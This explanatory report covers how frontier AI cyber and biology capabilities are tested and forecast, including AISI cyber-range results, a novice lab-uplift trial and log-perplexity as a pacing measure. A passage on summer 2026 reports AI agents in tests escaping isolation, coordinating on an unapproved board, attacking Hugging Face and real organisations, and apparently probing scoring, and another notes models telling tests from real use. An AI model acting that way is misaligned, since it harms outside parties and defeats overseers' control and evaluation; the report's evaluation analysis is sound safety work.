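Real attackers have to combine many such skills over hours or weeks. AISI tests this ability with The Last Ones, the simulated company network (or "cyber range") that Anterola and colleagues use for their proposed cyber threshold. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and limit it to 100 million tokens.

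In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count, though Anterola and colleagues give 2 of 10.

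The simulated company had no security staff and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network once it had access. The simulation also contains nothing of value, and a completed attack counts the same whether the network is meant to resemble a bakery's or a hospital's. The result therefore helps in estimating an attacker's chance of success, but provides little information about how much harm a successful attack would do.

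### How much ten attempts can show

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, about one in forty sets of ten attempts would have three or more successes, and if it were 65%, about one in forty would have three or fewer. The May result of six in ten is compatible with a true rate of 26% to 88%.

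The two ranges overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and chance alone decided which of the twenty attempts produced the nine successes, a gap of three or more successes between the versions would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the completion counts for The Last Ones don't establish that. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also includes progress made in failed attempts.

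Ruling out a skill takes more attempts than detecting it. To rule out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need *n* straight failures, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to years without a catastrophe. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 straight failures, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26%.

| Success rate to rule out | Straight failures needed | Chance that a model with this rate succeeds at least once in 20 tries |
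|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |

The last column matters because an attacker may be able to keep trying. A model that fails 19 times in 20 is useless for most office work, but it might be good enough for an attacker who needs only one success and can make twenty attempts. Real defenders may notice the failures, though, and make later attempts harder.

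Testers can afford to run many automated attempts. On a harder range that AISI used in December 2026, a typical successful run cost $168, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $10,000. More runs on one network make the estimate for that network more precise, but they don't show how the model would do against a company that arranges its computers differently.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

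Tests can't be repeated as easily when the subjects are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders, but the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

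For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday. They had goals and a full stock of equipment, but no protocols and nobody to ask. Their tasks were meant to represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The five tasks were a pipetting exercise, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The chatbots were the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

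Only four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell, DNA and virus tasks. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have given it the higher rate. Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Chatbot users also managed to grow cells about six days sooner.

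Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they may have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. The model gives an 85.5% probability that they helped at all. For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without chatbots, that interval corresponds to a change of between about two fewer and nine more successes per hundred people.

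Recording only whether participants finished a task also misses some of the effect. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants who got further in eight weeks might have finished in sixteen, but the trial ended too early to test this.

The chatbots were of limited use partly because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense for skills like handling cells without contaminating them. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Over six weeks, the chatbot users lost some confidence in the chatbots, while people in the other group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them.

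The trial does not rule out that chatbots help. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the core sequence without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its tasks also left out finding the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. These would make the work harder for a real attacker, so even the low success rates may overstate what a novice could do alone.

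The age of the models is a bigger problem. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. By late 2026 these models were several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

AISI has reported a much larger effect on a different measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. Both results can be right, because writing a plan mainly requires information, which chatbots supply, while the Boston participants also had to carry out their plans by hand. A company that tested only planning would get a figure several times higher than if it tested laboratory work, and neither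 figure would measure the uplift for a whole attack.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

If a model completes an attack in a test, it can do so at least under the conditions of that test. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Testers try to rule out these other explanations through elicitation, which includes trying different prompts, connecting the model to software, training it further on the task, and using versions that refuse fewer requests. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching this effort to what a likely attacker could manage, and treating results as valid only for a limited time, because users keep finding better techniques after a release.

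The number of tokens a model may use can greatly affect its test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget. They also had the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers per problem. Scores rose substantially in fields including computer security and mathematics, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. A test that keeps the same small budget year after year will therefore miss a growing part of what models can do.

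In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and this helped a lot on some tests. Attackers get this kind of feedback more in some fields than in others. A hacker learns within seconds whether a stolen password works, but someone trying to make a virus more contagious has no quick and safe way to check. A biology test that tells the model when it is right may therefore exaggerate the danger.

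A good test score thus sets a lower limit on the model's skill, but not on the harm the model would do outside the test. The test may have been easier than the real world, as The Last Ones was. Testers can also make mistakes that raise the score. And Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical.

### Tests that models outgrow

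A test stops being useful for measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. AISI uses a set of short security tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, though each was estimated to take an expert more than eight hours. Without a token limit, success rates are too high to estimate a time horizon, so AISI calculated one for Mythos Preview by limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

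METR has the same difficulty with its tasks, which are mostly in software, and considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. When a model reaches the top of such a scale, testers know it is at least that good but can't tell whether it is slightly better or ten times better. That difference might decide which safeguards the model needs.

A harder test may solve this problem only briefly. AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra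 succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even that would be far above what AISI had expected.

The result has limits. The models ran with their safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automatic protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also made the network easier than AISI had intended, by letting the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI believes that the models can probably do more than it measured, and it may be right about their skill.

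Expert forecasts are a poor replacement for running the test, and they have been wrong in both directions. Before the Boston trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the chatbot users to complete the core sequence, but 5.2% did. AISI expected Zero Energy to hold through 2026, and it didn't. These results fit a plausible pattern in which experts overestimate how much AI helps a novice working by hand and underestimate what it can do alone on a computer, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

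### Checking the ratings against the summer of 2026

Companies were already rating their models' cyber skills when, in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

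The earlier ratings of the models' skill hold up well. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. The High level includes the ability to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. AISI had shown in April that Mythos Preview could take over a small network. Anthropic had published no cyber threshold, but it had described Mythos Preview in its announcements as a major advance in hacking. Readers of these assessments should not have been surprised that such models could break into a company.

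A capability rating describes what a model could do if it could reach a target, but other people have to make sure that it can't. In these cases, the test environment was supposed to prevent access and failed, so testing exposed outside companies to the hazard that the tests were meant to measure. A developer that plans to release a model only after testing it may therefore create some of the exposure before release.

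The ratings also did not cover motive. AISI's April finding applied to a model that testers had explicitly told to attack. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model could correctly be rated High whether it attacked without being told to in one run out of three or never. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked. Threat models built around criminals and terrorists don't account for a motive like that. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control come closer to covering it, but the company calls most of them exploratory.

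The developers' cyber thresholds also describe a single model, which makes them a poor guide to how far an attack by many agents could reach. Several hundred agents working together against Hugging Face could try more routes at once than one agent could, and share what they found. A test of one copy of a model on one network can't measure the effect of that coordination.

The developers had designed their ratings mainly to warn about misuse after release, but the risk of accidents during testing was already known. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum warned that models with autonomous skills might take unexpected actions even in controlled settings. The warning came about fifteen months before the incident and included no estimate of probability or severity. The harm that followed was small compared with the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition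 of severe harm, but no capability rating had predicted that it would be small.

### Six objections to the measurements

Some of these gaps were visible in the first frameworks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined Anthropic's first policy as social scientists would examine a questionnaire, and raised six objections. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so under the policy Anthropic infers it from test results and other signs, then expresses it as an AI Safety Level. This method is valid if the level reflects the risk, and reliable if different testers arrive at the same level.

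| Objection in 2024 | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| The policy judges one model at a time, but several together might be dangerous | Little; the attack on Hugging Face was a case of this |
| It counts only harm that a model causes directly | Some thresholds now count harm that a model adds; slow or indirect routes, such as an arms race, remain hard to test |
| The higher safety levels have no definition or upper limit | Companies have described higher thresholds, though Anthropic found its own hard to apply |
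| Nobody has justified figures such as "thousands of deaths" | Little; companies and legislators have chosen different figures |
| Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm, can't cover every use | Laboratory trials and harder simulations have added evidence; the gap remains |
| Nobody holds a developer to account for rating a model too low | California requires published frameworks and incident reports |

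The objection to red-teaming has been answered best so far. In 2024 a company might ask a few specialists to question a model and report their impressions. The Boston trial had a control group and a success criterion fixed in advance, and AISI can run the same simulated attack on every new model. These methods depend less on individual testers' imagination, but they still cover only the attacks that somebody thought to simulate. Kasirzadeh's point that real use will differ from the test also applies to them.

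Test reliability has improved less. McFadyen and colleagues showed that a model's score depends on how many tokens and attempts testers allow, so two careful teams can get different results for the same model. They recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets and comparing models only at equal budgets. If companies did this, outsiders could at least see whether a model looked safe because it lacked a skill or because its test ended early.

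The objection about the death toll concerns a value judgement, so more testing won't settle it. Kasirzadeh worried that a company could argue for a higher figure to give its own model a lower rating. She wanted international groups from several disciplines to justify the figures. Researchers can test the objection about several models acting together, at least in part, by putting many agents into one simulation. She warned, though, that the results might not carry over to the real world.

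### How much of the severity can be known

Tests before release can show that a model has a skill, what the skill costs to use, and which steps of an attack the model still fails. They can also show that one model is more dangerous than another. A trial with enough participants and time can estimate uplift. These results all describe an attacker's chance of success, but the expected total harm also depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

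A rough calculation shows that even a trial that measured uplift perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty about expected harm. Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 groups a year would attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and that a successful attack could kill between 100 and 1,000,000 people. The number of attempts is then uncertain by a factor of 100 and the deaths per success by a factor of 10,000, which together make a factor of a million. The perfect trial would remove only a further factor of about 3.4, which comes from the Boston trial's interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the core sequence.

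Some of that uncertainty can be reduced in advance, mostly by people other than AI testers. Epidemiologists can estimate how far a known virus would spread, and a hospital can work out how long it could operate without its computers. A capability test shows which of these cases to consider. If a model can help only with a poison that doesn't spread from person to person, the upper end of the range falls from a million deaths to perhaps a few thousand.

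The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because it depends on who wants to do harm and whether they can get the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is evidence against the idea that a certain test score leads directly to disaster, but weaker evidence about the risk, since the released model had safeguards and serious attackers may need months to learn how to use it. By December, Engadget was reporting that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

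A company can still choose safeguards based on how much a model multiplies an attacker's chances of success, as in the hypothetical four-stage attack, but it can't work out from that multiplier how much to spend on them.

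## Forecasting when a model will reach a threshold

A capability test measures a model that already exists. New safeguards can take months to build, and developers run their full set of tests only at intervals. A developer that starts preparing when a test shows a model at the threshold will probably be late, so it has to estimate when a model will reach the threshold.

### How early the warning must come

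Suppose a measured capability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If it doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7 times in three months, 2.8 times in six and eightfold in a year.

For a developer, the relevant *t* is the time between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. Its models could pass the alert threshold the day after a test, go unnoticed for three months, and improve for another six while engineers work on the safeguards. In those nine months, the length of the tasks the models can complete would grow by a factor of 4.8. If the capability threshold is a task that takes an expert 40 hours, the alert threshold should therefore be about 8.4 hours. Testing monthly instead would allow an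 alert threshold of 12 hours, and testing quarterly but building safeguards in three months would allow 14.

Overestimating the doubling time quickly uses up the margin. If the same developer assumed a doubling time of eight months, it would set its alert threshold at 18 hours. If the true figure is four months, its models will go from 18 hours to 40 in four and a half months. The next test could come as late as three months into that period, leaving the developer six weeks to do six months' work.

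Progress is also less smooth than the formula because models arrive one at a time. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, as happened with Mythos Preview between April and May 2026.

### Computing power

Training compute is the earliest predictor because the developer chooses it before training begins. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the model) for each token of training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

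Legislators have used the number of operations in a model's training to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

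Such limits loosen as algorithms improve. If developers learn each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. It will be just as dangerous but fall well below California's limit. Compute can also be a misleading measure within a single year, because models trained with equal compute on different data can perform differently on the same task, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out. A regulator can therefore use a compute figure to see that a large model is coming, but can only roughly estimate from it what the model will be able to do.

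### Trends in test results

Forecasters can instead extend the trend in past test results. AISI did this for cyberattacks, using the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes the same figure. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

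Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, so a forecaster would have expected eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028 at the first rate (39 months) or in August 2027 at the revised rate (23 months). Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks in the spring of 2026. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its whole set, so some tasks may be easier than their stated length suggests. Even so, the faster forecast was off by more than a year.

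The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. This shows that no one model determined the past trend, but not that the next model will follow it.

Other groups get different rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research puts the doubling time for cyberattacks at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Over nine months, capability would triple at a doubling time of 5.7 months and grow more than fourfold at 4.2 months. AISI concludes that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

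Extrapolation can also predict that a model will reach a threshold sooner than it does. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. He reports that the length of real research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His objection is strong for thresholds on automated research but weaker for those on cyberattacks, because an attempt to break in usually ends in clear success or failure.

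A benchmark index combines results from many tests, which makes it less dependent on any one set of tasks. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the index's growth rate roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 with the appearance of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. This suggests to nostalgebraist that each company sped up once, when it adopted the new training method on a large scale.

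Others attribute the second acceleration to AI tools that help build AI. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A one-time change leaves a steeper but straight line, while AI that improves its own development could make the line keep getting steeper. Anthropic relied on expected progress of this kind when it declared its research threshold met.

### Log-perplexity

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its average error at this task is its log-perplexity, or loss. Developers can measure it before the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the natural logarithm, average the results and reverse the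 sign:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 20%, its log-perplexity is 1.23. Its perplexity is *e* to that power, or 3.4, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero.

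In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They come from code in OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. The second and third columns below are calculated from the first.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
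|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

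The improvements look small for a single token but multiply over a longer text. The model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models by their loss at predicting text, and that this measure could help set common limits on development. Benchmarks that suited GPT-2 were too easy by GPT-4, but predicting text remains a usable test for every generation. Loss also reflects efficiency gains that a compute figure misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers loss to compute for that reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

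### How well loss itself can be forecast

Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, a regularity that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts among the most important findings in the field. The usual formula, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give it, is

*L* = *ε* + *ζ*/*p*^*ι* + *η*/*d*^*κ*,

where *p* is now the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other values by training small models. The term *ε* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If both exponents were 0.3 and the developer divided its computing power in the best way, ten times as much compute would remove about 29% of the loss above *ε*.

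Making these estimates requires care. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried many combinations of training settings at each size. They saw no regular curve with 4 combinations and needed 256 to get an accurate one, which they tested on a model of 268 million parameters. Today's leading models are vastly larger, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve further.

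The curve also assumes that the training method stays the same, which OpenAI's record does not support. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the company's published scores, excluding an internal model's. Until February 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the first line at the start of 2026 would have expected getting from 0.76 to 0.70 to take two years and nine months, but at the new rate it takes under five months.

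Whether the new rate will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated research gains at once, with plenty of spare computing power to exploit them. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until a better one is found. Pachocki's account is broadly compatible. He mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a smaller extent. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and thinks a large number of AI-made advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

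### Objections to the measure

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in this score. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out advances made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, the *ε* in the formula, and nobody knows its value.

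The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large an improvement is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the reducible error. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes a fifth. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow near the floor, while small gains bring larger leaps in ability. If he is right, an alert threshold expressed in log-perplexity would give less warning the closer models came to the floor.

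Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, welcomed the data but thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half of the picture. He also mentions a concern about tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for this. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.91. If a new tokeniser divides the same text into 900 tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the score rises to 1.01. That increase of 0.10 is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and a model that scores 0.81. Scoring per character instead of per token would avoid the problem.

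The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve, with its sudden bend, is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but concedes that it is possible and that there is little test text. Data from a second company could help settle the matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows Anthropic's curve, in which loss also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit.

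PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief as saying that scores from different companies can't be compared directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could manipulate the score. For example, somebody could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would score terribly on ordinary text. Loss has been informative partly because developers were honestly trying to lower it, and they could stop trying once a low score brought restrictions.

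The most important objection for forecasting comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki similarly writes that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. The last column of the table was written afterwards, and a forecaster in 2023 could not have filled it in even if they had known the whole first column.

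### The same loss with different abilities

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and differ little in log-perplexity, yet GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 also has about the same log-perplexity as the much later GPT-5.5. The tokeniser may explain part of these similarities, since a switch to fewer, longer tokens would hide some real improvement in prediction. But it can hardly explain all of them, because Pachocki himself says that reasoning greatly improves ability without changing log-perplexity.

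A developer that used loss as its only early warning would have seen almost no change over those three years. It would have had no reason to test more often, even though its models progressed from following a line of reasoning to doing long technical tasks.

Pachocki would reply that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training brings them out. On that view, GPT-4 already had much of GPT-5.2's ability in latent form, and loss measures what developers may eventually get out of a model. This may well be right, but it makes loss a poor guide to dates, because the delay between a latent ability and a usable one depends on when someone invents the method that brings it out. For reasoning, that took years. The delay may be much shorter for a model that already reasons well, which could be why new abilities followed so quickly when loss fell in 2026.

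Epoch's index captured the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But a developer can score a model only after training it, and a gain of 28 points doesn't show whether the model has become better at mathematics or at breaking into networks.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The case for expecting surprises in what models can do goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, and larger ones suddenly did well. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no sign of the improvement. Many readers took this as evidence that nobody could predict such abilities.

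*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues in response that the scoring often creates the jump. If a test counts an answer as correct only when every part is right, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score moves. If the model has the same independent chance *q* of getting each part right, it gets all *k* parts right with probability *q*^*k*. The table applies this formula to a 10-token answer and to a 32-step attack, the length of the attack in AISI's simulated company network.

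| Success on each part | All 10 tokens right | All 32 steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Between the second row and the last, the success rate on each step rises by a tenth, and the chance of completing the attack rises more than twentyfold. A model with the second row's success rate would fail all ten attempts in a typical test about 70% of the time.

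Even if the jump is a mirage, the harm may arrive as suddenly as the all-or-nothing score suggests, because many attacks fail unless every step succeeds. Schaeffer's argument is still useful to forecasters because the partial score rises earlier. AISI's average number of steps completed, for example, is a leading indicator of the number of completed attacks.

Giving partial credit doesn't remove every jump in performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work that found some improvements to be "stubbornly emergent" whichever measure researchers used.

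*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews other research that tried to predict abilities from loss instead of model size. A 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that abilities follow loss more closely than they follow the number of parameters, and that a sudden ability often appears once loss falls below a certain value. This supports Pachocki's choice of measure. Other researchers tried to find that value early by training smaller models directly on the task. This made the ability appear sooner, and they used the shift to estimate the loss at which it would appear without the extra training. Researchers have also predicted a model's loss on one set of text from its loss on another, for training runs with up to about twenty times as much compute, which is evidently easier than predicting abilities.

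To check how often loss predicts performance on particular tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to use, or fell as models improved.

The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a result. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text by how well they answered questions in a conversation. Models trained on one collection seemed to give better answers for a given loss on general web text, but the other collection seemed better when the researchers measured loss on computer code. OpenAI's figures come from computer code, and Pachocki says code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Small changes to a test also mattered.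 One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

Lourie and colleagues draw on two projects with fairly small models and acknowledge that better methods may improve the success rate. No such method seems to be widely accepted yet. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which trains a neural network to make these predictions without assuming a fixed formula, still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

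### Predicting a score and predicting a danger

*Small-Scale Experiments* is more optimistic about loss, but for a narrower purpose. It assumes, based on experiments from 2025, that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they had the same training data, even if their size and design differ. A researcher can use this to choose between two designs without knowing what either model will eventually do. It doesn't help a safety team trying to predict what the first model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, because there is no earlier model with that loss to compare it to. Training data also changes from one generation to the next, so the assumption's condition isn't met.

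Forecasting whether a planned training run will produce a dangerous ability therefore takes several steps, each less reliable than the one before. A developer can predict loss from compute fairly well as long as its methods don't change. It can predict a score on a known task from loss in perhaps two cases out of five, going by the 46 tasks. It can't predict a score for an ability that nobody has written a test for.

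When OpenAI tested its models on open mathematics problems, the test detected a sudden improvement at once but gave little warning of it. The company had been giving its models these problems for more than a year before one at about 0.76 began solving them in large numbers. Pachocki describes watching the answers arrive as surreal.

In other cases there may be no suitable test. In December 2026 American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz mentions this in *AI #197* and warns that AI will gain abilities people were not considering in advance. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but testers using a cyber threshold based on taking over company networks would have little reason to check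 whether a model can find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption.

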